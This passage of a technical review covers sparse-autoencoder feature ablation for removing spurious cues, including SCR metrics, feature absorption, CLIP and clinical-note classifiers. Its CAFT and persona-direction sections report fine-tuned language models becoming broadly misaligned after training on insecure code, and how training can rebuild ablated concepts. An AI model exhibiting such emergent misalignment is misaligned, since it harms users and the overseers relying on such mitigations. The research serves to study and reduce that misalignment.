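where A_base is the accuracy before ablation, A_abl the accuracy after it, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. In Marks and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-70M, ablation without retraining raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the oracle reached 93.0%. That gives 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. The same calculation for Gemma-2-2B gives only 8.3/27.3, or 0.30. A negative score means that ablation made the classifier worse.

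The gender probe uses information that SHIFT was designed to do without. Every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman, so a gender probe trained there would learn the same mixture of cues as the profession classifier. Isolating gender requires biographies of male nurses and female professors, labelled by gender. Karvonen and colleagues note that their selection method corresponds to the feature skyline in the original SHIFT experiment, which used the balanced set. A high SCR score therefore shows that a dictionary represents gender and profession with largely separate features, but not that a person without those labels would find the right features or realise that gender was the problem.

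Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to SHIFT. They took the features that matter most to the biased classifier, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how strongly each one relates to gender and to the professions, and ablated those rated as unrelated to profession. After some adjustments to the prompt, agreement with human ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude tended to miss real connections, which risks ablating features that do relate to profession. The list of concepts included gender, so this version also does not test whether a judge would discover the spurious cue unprompted. Scores with and without the language-model filter correlated at 0.81, and *SAEBench* uses only the probe.

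### A classifier with too little bias to remove

The test only works if the classifier has learned both cues. On the balanced set, its accuracies at predicting profession and gender can average at most 75%, because for a male nurse or a female professor, any answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender, and vice versa. If the classifier scores 95% on profession and 50% on gender, it barely relies on gender, so there is almost nothing to correct.

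Training settings can produce this situation by accident. When Karvonen and colleagues used a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's accuracy on gender was below 55%, close to chance. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two cues, while a high learning rate made the strength and direction of the bias vary. They chose batches of 16 and kept only class pairs on which the probe scored at least 60% for both cues.

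Even then, the Gemma probe for professors and nurses relied mainly on profession, which it predicted with 86% accuracy, compared with 64% for gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task on this model and ablated profession features to improve the prediction of gender. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose to 83% and profession accuracy fell to 65%. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but it would not be useful as a correction. Marks and colleagues' classifier for the same model and professions had relied more on gender, because of the layer they chose. The amount of bias to remove depends on such choices as well as on the data.

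### Results by model and dictionary

One better SAE can replace many older ones. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the original experiment on Pythia-70M with a single TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input. Ablating its gender features raised accuracy at predicting professions from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the 16 standard SAEs that Marks and colleagues had used throughout the network.

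*SAEBench* extended the test to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. It averages scores over several pairs of professions and several pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the spurious cue is whether the review is positive. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest at the usual levels of sparsity. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages it to learn general concepts. Standard ReLU SAEs scored lowest. Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on Pythia-160M, possibly because a model that small represents concepts such as profession less robustly.

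Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, but on Gemma-2-2B most SAE types scored lower on SCR as dictionary size increased, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. This may be because ablating 20 features removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. That can't fully explain the decline, because most types still got worse with size when *SAEBench* varied the number of ablated features from 5 to 500. The ranking of SAE types was stable between 5 and 50 features but no longer held at 500, which is more than a person could reasonably inspect.

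Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether several SAEs work better than one. They either averaged eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, or "boosted" them by training each on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They also trained one large SAE with as many features as the eight together. These are the SCR scores after ablating 20 features, for two of their four pairs of professions:

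| Model and professions | One SAE | One large SAE | Eight averaged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, professor/nurse | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| Pythia-160M, architect/journalist | 0.485 | 0.703 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 0.406 | 0.154 | 0.415 | 0.594 |
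| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | −0.391 | −0.339 | −0.259 | −0.528 |

Scores differ more between models than between methods. The Pythia-70M scores are far below the 0.86 from the original SHIFT experiment on the same model. That experiment removed 55 features from many parts of the network, whereas this one removed 20 features of a ReLU SAE at a single layer.

Gadgil and colleagues suggest that averaging does badly on Pythia-70M because it produces redundant features. If each of eight SAEs has five features for gender, the combined dictionary has 40, and ablating 20 removes only half of them. But on Pythia-160M, averaging beat the single SAE for all four pairs, so redundancy does not always outweigh the benefit of extra features.

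The negative scores on Gemma may make the damage look worse than it is if the classifier had little bias to begin with. For example, if accuracy starts at 90% and the oracle reaches 96%, losing three points gives a score of −0.5.

Changing how an SAE is trained can also help, though again not equally on every model. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have an inner product of 1, which ties the direction that detects the feature to the direction that writes it back. With 65,000 features, this improved SCR on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level tested. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better with up to about 110 features active at a time, and aligned training was better above that.

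### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs data with two labels, such as profession and gender. Karvonen and colleagues also introduced *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. They train a separate probe to recognise each class, ablate the features most important to one of them, and measure the effect on all the probes:

S_TPP = (mean drop in accuracy for the targeted class) − (mean drop for the other classes)

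Suppose ablating the features for "accountant" lowers the accountant probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and lowers the accuracy of the probes for other professions by one point on average. The contribution to the score is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. If the other probes had also lost 25 points, the contribution would be 0.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE did relatively well on TPP when they left out the language-model judge. They attribute this to the SAE having about 9,000 features active at once, several times the number of entries in the activation. *SAEBench* also reports higher TPP scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model than for those trained on the finished model. The probes on the random model were less accurate to start with, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare. On SCR, the SAEs trained on the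 finished model did better.

### Why ablation leaves part of a concept behind

A feature that appears to track a concept can still miss some of its instances. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", carried the information about its first letter. Ablating this second feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the letter, but ablation had no significant effect if they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

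Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and trace it to the penalty that keeps SAE coefficients sparse. Suppose "actress" and "female" have perpendicular unit directions, and every text about an actress activates both at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct the activation perfectly, with coefficients that sum to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions does the same with a coefficient of √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours an "actress" feature that includes the female direction and a "female" feature that doesn't activate for actresses. Ablating the "female" feature then leaves the activation for an actress's biography unchanged, and a classifier can still detect her gender from it.

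Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their experiments concern spelling, so they do not show how much gender information remains in the biography task. But absorption is a plausible reason why SCR scores fall as dictionaries grow. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved on SCR as they grew, and their absorption increased only slightly.

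*Feature hedging* is a related fault that occurs when an SAE has too few features to separate concepts that tend to appear together. Suppose an SAE has a nursing feature but no gender feature, and 90% of the nurses in its training text are women. If the nursing feature is active at strength 1 for every nurse, the direction with the lowest squared error is nursing + 0.9 × female. Its average squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.9 for a pure nursing direction. Ablating this feature to remove its gender information also removes nursing information.

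An SAE with more features can have a separate gender feature, but absorption is also more likely. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smallest dictionary is narrow by design, so hedging could occur there.

### Simple baselines

Ranking SAEs against one another does not show that an SAE is the best tool for removing an unwanted concept. A trainer who has the labels for SCR's gender probe could also remove the gender direction from the activations directly. LEACE, a linear concept erasure method published in 2023, calculates the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the concept. Like the gender probe, it needs examples that separate gender from profession, because erasing gender using the ambiguous set alone would erase profession too. Karvonen and colleagues mention LEACE as related work but leave it out of their experiments because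 they aim to measure SAE quality, not to improve on existing erasure methods.

*SAEBench* includes principal component analysis as a baseline, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It tests each component as if it were an SAE feature. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, which *SAEBench* keeps for coverage. A good score on those tasks is a reason to prefer one SAE to another, but not to prefer SAEs to simpler methods.

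### Ablating features in CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) applied a similar procedure to images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an image by choosing the class whose caption fits it best. It does this without fine-tuning, so the unwanted associations come from its original training.

They used two standard datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to classify gender and the spurious cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is whether the background shows water or land. For each layer, they divided the training images by whether the cue was present and selected every feature j that satisfied

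(mean activation with the cue) > (mean activation without it) + τ

The features selected using a threshold τ are then set to zero. A low τ selects many features, including some only weakly related to the cue, and raising it narrows the selection to the strongest.

Joseph and colleagues chose τ on a validation set by trying values between 0.000001 and 1. Their strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Their relaxed rule put the worst group first and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Both rules require validation images labelled for the class and the cue, which is the kind of disambiguating data that SHIFT is meant to avoid. The results below come from a separate test set and show worst-group accuracy in percent at the best layer:

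| Dataset | No ablation | CLIP's own neurons, relaxed rule | SAE features, strict rule | SAE features, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78 | 80.56 | 81.11 | 86.67 |
| Waterbirds | 22.43 | 22.43 | 24.61 | 36.6 |

Ablating random features made almost no difference, so the selection rule finds features that matter. SAE features also did better than CLIP's own neurons, and overall accuracy rose slightly on both datasets.

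These gains are less certain than the precise percentages imply. The CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 images. If so, the strict rule corrected six more of them and the relaxed rule corrected 16 more. The table also reports the best result across 12 layers and several kinds of SAE, selected on the test images, so a trainer who had to choose the layer in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains. On Waterbirds, even the best result has a worst-group accuracy well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

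The same study tested defences against *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else, and CLIP classifies the image by the word. Joseph and colleagues ablated 495 of the 49,152 features in CLIP's last layer, which reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 percentage points. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, which does not examine the model's internals or change the model, but trains an extra token to place before the class name in each caption. On three sets of attacked images, accuracy was 66%, 63% and 54% without a defence, 72%, 67% and 79% with ablation, and 73%, 66% and 83% with Defense-Prefix. Using both together gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

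## Concept ablation fine-tuning: blocking a concept while the model trains

SCR and the CLIP experiments ablate the unwanted concept after training, when the network already depends on it. SHIFT's optional last step instead retrains the classification head while the gender features stay switched off. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this idea from a small head to the language model itself. The trainer finds directions that represent the unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the unchanged training data without using them.

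Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe two versions. CAFT-PCA takes its directions from principal component analysis, and CAFT-SAE takes them from a sparse autoencoder. Both act on the residual stream and require someone to label the directions that carry the concept.

### The projection and its gradient

Let the columns of a matrix V be the unwanted directions, with unit length and perpendicular to one another. At the chosen layer, the method replaces each activation h with

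h′ = h − VVᵀh

The product Vᵀh measures how far h extends along each direction, and multiplying by V turns these measurements back into a vector to subtract from h. When V has a single column, this is the formula x − (x·v)v for ablating one direction. If the directions overlap, as SAE features often do, the trainer must first find perpendicular directions that span the same space. Otherwise the formula subtracts the shared part twice.

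The later layers see only h′. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the chain rule gives (I − VVᵀ)g as the gradient with respect to h. Its component along V is

Vᵀ(I − VVᵀ)g = Vᵀg − Vᵀg = 0

because VᵀV = I. Changing h along V therefore has no effect on the loss, and training has no reason to write more of the concept there. The same holds for reading it. For a linear readout with weights w, the gradient on w is an error term multiplied by h′, which contains nothing along V, so that part of w keeps its starting value.

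The projection blocks new learning along V but doesn't erase what the model had already learned. If the trainer switches the projection off after fine-tuning, any of the original model's connections along V will work again.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's activations are (t, 2s), where t is the intended signal and s is a spurious cue. Both are +1 or −1, and in the training data both equal the label y. A linear readout starts with zero weights, and every training example moves them in the direction (1, 2), so they end up as c(1, 2) for some positive c. The logit, whose sign gives the answer, is then c(t + 4s). In test cases where the cue is reversed, s = −t, so the logit is −3ct and every answer is wrong.

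Projecting out the second coordinate leaves (t, 0). The weights become c(1, 0), so the logit is ct and every answer is right. The second weight stays at zero, so here the trainer can turn off the projection after training without changing the result.

Now suppose the activations also contain a second copy of the cue, with strength r, which the trainer has missed. The activations are (t, 2s, rs) before the projection and (t, 0, rs) after it. The readout learns the weights c(1, 0, r), so its logit is c(t + r²s).

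| What the readout receives | Weights it learns | Logit in training | Logit when s = −t |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, 2s) | c(1, 2) | 5cy | −3ct |
| (t, 0) | c(1, 0) | cy | ct |
| (t, 0, rs) | c(1, 0, r) | c(1 + r²)y | c(1 − r²)t |

The strength is squared because a stronger copy produces larger activations and also gets a larger weight. At r = 0.5 the test logit is 0.75ct, and the fix works. At r = 1 the logit is zero. At r = 1.5 it is −1.25ct, and every answer is wrong again. The classifier gets every training example right in all these cases. Without disambiguating data, the trainer cannot tell from the classifier's answers whether the projection removed enough of the cue.

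In a real network, such a copy could survive in an SAE's error term or in a feature that has absorbed part of the concept.

### How training can rebuild the concept

In the example, only the readout learns. In fine-tuning, the layers before the projection usually learn too, and they can create a new copy of the cue. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a two-layer linear model. The old encoding along V stays frozen, as the gradient calculation implies, but the first layer starts writing the cue along the direction that the readout already uses for the intended signal. How fast this happens depends on how strongly the model's remaining errors correlate with the cue. In the paper's simulation, the correlation between the cue and the readout's input along that direction rose from 0.02 just after the projection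 to 0.61.

The toy classifier can show the consequence. Let its input be (t, 2s), and add a trainable first layer that initially copies this input unchanged. The projection then removes the second coordinate. The first coordinate is at + 2bs, with a = 1 and b = 0 at the start, and the readout multiplies it by a weight w that starts at zero. Under gradient descent with small steps, b grows twice as fast as a, because the input contains the cue at twice the strength. Hence b = 2(a − 1), and on the reversed test cases the logit is

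w(a − 2b)t = w(4 − 3a)t

The answers are right until a reaches 4/3 and wrong afterwards. Small-step gradient descent also keeps w² equal to a² + b² − 1, so at that point w is about 1.11, the training logit is about 2.95, and the logistic loss is about 0.05. In this example, the ablation works early in training but fails if training continues, and the training data gives no indication of when to stop.

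A network with residual connections, like most language models, has more ways to rebuild the cue. Fel and colleagues show that the projection freezes the component along V only in the output weights of the last block before it. Every earlier block's output passes through other layers before the projection, so changes to what that block writes along V can still affect the result.

Their experiments with Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious cue, agree with this. When they froze the image model, projecting out the background nearly matched the accuracy of training on balanced data. The result was different when they trained the whole model and applied LEACE, the linear erasure method, at an intermediate layer. A newly trained linear probe could barely detect the background at that layer, but could detect it again within two layers.

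Periodically finding the concept's direction again and projecting out the new one can still fail to block the concept. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network where the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. When they updated the projection every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear copy of the feature between updates. Each new projection then cut accuracy to about 50%, because the copy shared its direction with legitimate features. When they updated it every 10 steps or more often, almost no linear trace of the feature remained, yet accuracy was still 80% immediately after a new projection. The network had learned a nonlinear encoding that no linear projection at that layer would remove. This was a single run of a toy model, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs in language models.

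### Results on multiple-choice questions and insecure code

CAFT co-author Marks says the team first tested the method on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, a setting he considers only slightly richer than classification. They later tested it by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. He says the model learned the coding task and was up to ten times less misaligned than after ordinary fine-tuning, with no changes to the training data.

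The size of the reduction depends on the version. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list these figures for a 32-billion-parameter coding model, excluding incoherent answers from the misalignment rate:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT-SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |

CAFT-PCA reduces misalignment eightfold, while CAFT-SAE reduces it by less than half. Models trained with either method also learn less of the task. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so ordinary fine-tuning added 54 percentage points. CAFT-PCA kept 83% of that gain and CAFT-SAE kept 88%. This loss is consistent with Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' objection that ablation also deletes content the task may need. The two CAFT rows appear to come from the original experiments, so small differences between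 the rows may reflect the training setup.

A low misalignment rate after ordinary fine-tuning also limits what these figures can show. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, put CAFT's reduction in misalignment at about tenfold on the two models in the original tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. In their own experiments with insecure code, only two of twelve open models became misaligned consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, a size at which nobody had tested CAFT.

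Schreiber and Goldstein favour early stopping, which requires only saved checkpoints and a way to test them, but they credit CAFT with a better trade-off between misalignment and task performance. That comparison uses published results for different models, so it doesn't establish that CAFT would beat early stopping on the same model. CAFT also takes more preparation, since the SAE version requires an SAE for each model and a person to interpret its features.

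*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment from another 2026 paper, in which researchers projected out a single persona direction throughout LoRA fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. Ablating a random direction of matched size left misalignment at 4.4%, so the choice of direction accounts for most of the effect. When the researchers updated all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, the same ablation reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. The ablation may have missed a copy of the persona, or training may have rebuilt one, but the remaining misalignment could also have a cause unrelated to the persona, and these figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

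### A concept that the data require

CAFT was less effective at preventing another side effect of fine-tuning. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow subject, the model's activations shift towards that subject even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this shift with CAFT. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original at each of the first five token positions, which gave five vectors. They then repeated the fine-tuning while projecting out the space spanned by these vectors at the middle layer.

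They tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on three sets of synthetic documents that taught false facts, including one set about baking cakes. The ablation reduced the traces only modestly. They also had an AI agent try to infer the subject of the fine-tuning from the traces, and by that measure the ablation helped in only one model.

A model can learn to write insecure code without representing a malicious author, but it cannot predict documents about cakes as well without representing cakes. Training therefore keeps rewarding the model for rebuilding the concept as long as this would reduce the remaining errors, as in Fel and colleagues' analysis. The experiment also ablated only one layer, so the model could have represented the subject again in later ones.

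### Ablation compared with steering

Steering during training changes the same activations as ablation but lets the trainer choose the sign and strength. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) contrast ablation, which removes the concept's representation, with steering towards the concept, which supplies it during training, as in the preventative steering with persona vectors that Kaczér and colleagues mention. Bhalla and colleagues also steer in the opposite direction, an option ablation lacks, when they want the model to learn more of a trait.

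Suppose the training answers express a trait at level 1, and the model's weights initially contribute nothing to it. Ordinary fine-tuning raises their contribution to 1. If the trainer steers by −2 during training, the weights have to contribute 3 to match the data, so the model expresses the trait at level 3 once the steering stops. Steering by +1 matches the data immediately, so the weights' contribution stays at 0. Ablation also leaves it at 0, because nothing the weights add along the trait's direction reaches the output, but the model still has to match the answers in some other way.

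Steering away from a bad trait during training can therefore make the final model worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that steering away from the persona direction while updating all the weights raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Steering by a random vector of the same size lowered it. The researchers tried this only once, but the result differs greatly from those of their ablation runs.

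Ablation suits an unwanted concept that the model doesn't need, particularly when the trainer has no good way to choose a steering strength. If the training answers express the unwanted trait, steering towards it has an advantage because the model can still fit those answers. Ablation leaves an error that the model can reduce by rebuilding the trait elsewhere.

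## Classifiers for hospital notes and photographs

A model fine-tuned on one hospital's notes may learn from how the notes are written as well as from what they say about patients. Templates, separators and standard phrases can correlate with patient deaths, but another hospital will use different ones. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to remove such cues with CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), which, like concept ablation fine-tuning, blocks unwanted features during training.

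The task is to predict whether a patient who leaves hospital alive after intensive care will die within 30 days. The data are 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About 1,830 of the notes belong to patients who died in that period. Mu and Chen used two language models pretrained on medical text: ClinicalBERT, which reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which reads up to 4,096. Many notes are longer than that, so CAST splits them into overlapping chunks and learns how much weight to give each chunk.

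### Labelling features as clinical or artefact

Mu and Chen trained SAEs with 8,192 features on 200,000 hospital notes. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. Gemini described each feature, assigned it to one of seven categories and labeled whether it was related to mortality. If a feature represented a diagnosis, Gemini also chose standard diagnostic codes from a list of search results, which kept it from inventing codes.

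They repeated this three times. CAST removes a feature only if all three runs classify it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run classified as artefacts met this standard. The features that did include those for line breaks, semicolons, tick-box marks and the placeholders that replace names and dates in the research data. Notes in a working hospital contain real names and dates, so a model that relied on the placeholders would lose that cue there.

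In SHIFT, a person judges only the features with large effects on the classifier, whereas CAST labels the whole dictionary and removes every confirmed artefact, however small its effect. Neither needs disambiguating data. The three runs agreed well (Fleiss' κ of 0.75–0.81 for artefacts), but repeated runs of one model can make the same mistake, and no clinician checked the labels. Gemini also labelled 71–80% of features as related to mortality, which suggests a generous standard that may have left some artefacts in place.

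### Subtracting the artefacts

At the chosen layer, CAST replaces the activation hₜ of each token t with

h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ dⱼ

The sum runs over the artefact features, zₜⱼ is the strength of feature j on that token, and dⱼ is the feature's direction. This is ordinary feature ablation applied to many features at once. It leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the model keeps any clinical or artefact information that the dictionary misses.

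CAST freezes the layers up to the subtraction and trains only the later ones. ClinicalBERT has 12 layers, so a subtraction at layer 11 leaves one trainable, along with the parts that combine the chunks and make the prediction. Freezing the earlier layers prevents them from rebuilding the cue in the way Fel and colleagues analysed, but the later layers can still learn to use traces that the subtraction missed. CAST also applies the subtraction when the finished model makes predictions.

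### Results on discharge notes

The main measure is F1, which combines the share of deaths that the model predicts with the share of its death predictions that are correct. For example, a model that correctly predicts 40% of deaths and is right in 24% of its death predictions has an F1 of 0.30. F1 depends on the threshold of predicted risk at which the model predicts death. Mu and Chen report F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at one tuned on validation data. AUROC and PR-AUC measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, regardless of threshold. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, and PR-AUC summarises the accuracy of its death predictions across all thresholds.

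These are averages over both models and, for each model, over subtraction at layer 8 and at layer 11. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the same layers as CAST.

| Method | F1, threshold 0.5 | F1, tuned threshold | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.223 | 0.291 | 0.845 | 0.237 |
| Deleting artefacts from the text | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.843 | 0.231 |
| Self-Regul (TopK SAE) | 0.174 | 0.261 | 0.841 | 0.221 |
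| SAE-Probe (TopK SAE) | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.804 | 0.168 |
| CAST (TopK SAE) | 0.291 | 0.305 | 0.857 | 0.247 |
| CAST (Matryoshka SAE) | 0.272 | 0.292 | 0.849 | 0.246 |

CAST's large advantage over ordinary fine-tuning at the fixed threshold of 0.5 becomes small once the threshold is tuned. During training, the loss counts each death about 26 times as heavily as each survival, which inflates the predicted risks, so the fixed threshold produces too many false alarms. With Longformer at layer 11, tuning the threshold raised the ordinary model's F1 from 0.176 to 0.329. CAST with a TopK SAE scored 0.279 at the fixed threshold and 0.341 at the tuned one, so tuning alone gave most of the improvement that tuning and CAST gave together.

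Mu and Chen tested the differences by resampling the test set 10,000 times. CAST did not significantly improve PR-AUC or F1 at the tuned threshold in any of the eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, though it improved AUROC in four. Each result comes from a single training run, and resampling the test set doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

CAST made the predicted probabilities more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, but they remained poor. Its best Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.051, while giving every patient the average risk of 3.6% would score 0.035. It would be fairer to compare CAST with the ordinary model after recalibrating that model's probabilities on validation data, which is a standard remedy and takes much less work.

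Training more layers also helped. When Mu and Chen froze ClinicalBERT only up to layer 4, ordinary fine-tuning reached an F1 of 0.294 and a PR-AUC of 0.243, nearly matching CAST's 0.296 and 0.246 at layer 11. At layer 4, CAST with a TopK SAE did slightly better, with 0.306 and 0.257, but the Matryoshka version fell to 0.231 and 0.234. For Longformer at layer 4, the Matryoshka version had the higher F1.

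The other two SAE methods leave the whole language model frozen. SAE-Probe trains a classifier on the feature activations. Self-Regul subtracts the same artefact features as CAST, then trains a linear classifier that is penalised for relying on them. CAST can adapt the upper layers to the task, so its lead over these methods may come partly from having more trainable parameters. SAE-Probe also loses any information the features don't capture. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found a similar loss in a model of coded hospital records. On MIMIC-IV, classifiers had an AUROC of 0.836 with SAE features and 0.914 with the original activations.

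Mu and Chen take their figures for language models without fine-tuning from Yoon, Chen and colleagues' *LCD benchmark* (2024), which introduced the task. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.324 and Llama-3-8B had 0.195. CAST's best results were 0.323 at the fixed threshold and 0.341 at a tuned one, so a small fine-tuned model can roughly match GPT-4 on this task. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and *ClinicRealm*, which tests mortality prediction from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV notes, reports strong results for newer language models.

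### Deleting the artefacts instead

If line breaks and placeholders mislead the model, a trainer could delete them from the notes before fine-tuning. Mu and Chen included this baseline but describe it only briefly. With ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deletion and CAST had the same F1 at the tuned threshold (0.300) and nearly the same PR-AUC (0.245 and 0.246). At layer 8, deletion lowered PR-AUC from 0.209 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.185, while CAST raised it to 0.236. Each method was run only once, so some of that difference may be chance.

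Some artefacts are hard to delete. One feature responds to the transition from a section on the patient's response to a section on the plan, which no single string of characters marks. Separators may also help the model parse a note, so removing them could do harm. CAST's better average PR-AUC is some evidence for intervening on the activations, but weaker evidence than the F1 scores at the fixed threshold suggest. Most of the benefit might come from using the features to find what to delete, as with the gendered words in the biographies.

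### Blocking clinical features as a control

To check whether the choice of features matters, Mu and Chen compared blocking artefact features with blocking the same number of mortality-related features at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT. Blocking artefact features raised F1 and PR-AUC above ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking mortality-related features lowered both. Gemini's labels therefore distinguish features the model needs from features it can do without. The experiment doesn't show that removing artefacts is better than removing other dispensable features. Blocking a random set of the same size, as Marks and colleagues did to test SHIFT, would have tested this.

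The artefacts were probably mostly noise rather than shortcuts, because removing them improved results on notes from the same hospital. A shortcut predicts the outcome within the hospital where the model learned it, so removing it should reduce accuracy there and increase it elsewhere. Noise, by contrast, is easy to overfit with fewer than 2,000 positive examples, so removing it can help within the same hospital.

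### No test at another hospital

CAST is meant to help models keep working when used at a different hospital, but Mu and Chen did not test it on another hospital's data. They trained on MIMIC-IV and also tested on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital. The databases differ in period, note templates and record system, but they decline to call this a test of distribution shift.

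According to PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the databases, both also contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012. PhysioNet offers a subset of MIMIC-III without the shared patients, but Mu and Chen do not mention using it or removing the overlap, so some test notes may describe admissions that the model saw in training. On this test, CAST with a TopK SAE raised average F1 from 0.262 to 0.309 but PR-AUC only from 0.268 to 0.273, much the same pattern as on MIMIC-IV. The comparison does not include the deletion baseline.

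### Checking which concepts the model uses

After training, CAST estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction:

Aⱼ(x) = Σₜ zₜⱼ (∇ₜs · dⱼ)

Here s is the logit for death and ∇ₜs is its gradient with respect to the activation of token t. A positive value means the feature pushed the prediction towards death. This is attribution patching applied to the logit instead of the loss, which avoids the error caused by a nearly flat loss. In the toy example from the SHIFT section, the score was linear in the feature, so the estimate would be exact.

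Real networks are not linear, so Mu and Chen compared the estimates with actual ablations on 30 notes. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.976, but the estimated sizes were less reliable, with an average relative error of 38%.

Many of the influential features make medical sense, but others are suspicious. Palliative care pushed predictions towards death, and walking independently pushed them away from it. Mu and Chen's main list labels one feature "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but their longer list describes the same feature as worsening symptoms in general. Its example passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor. If so, Gemini labelled boilerplate as a clinical concept, and CAST left the feature in the model. The strongest push towards death in the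 longer list came from a feature for a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. An audit that exposes such features is useful even if CAST predicts no better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it requires someone to read the passages as well as the labels.

### Concept-guided fine-tuning of image classifiers

CAST names what a model should ignore. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, take the opposite approach and specify what an image classifier should use. Their method, CFT, works mainly on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The preparation and training have four steps:

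1. GPT-4o-mini lists concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, finds those concepts in each training image. Together, the outlined regions form a mask.
3. A method called AttnLRP traces the classifier's score back through the network and gives each patch a relevance between 0 and 1.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that relevance rises inside the mask and falls outside it.

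If Φₚ is the relevance of patch p, the two parts of the relevance loss are

L_concept = −(average of ln Φₚ inside the mask)

L_background = −(average of ln(1 − Φₚ) outside the mask)

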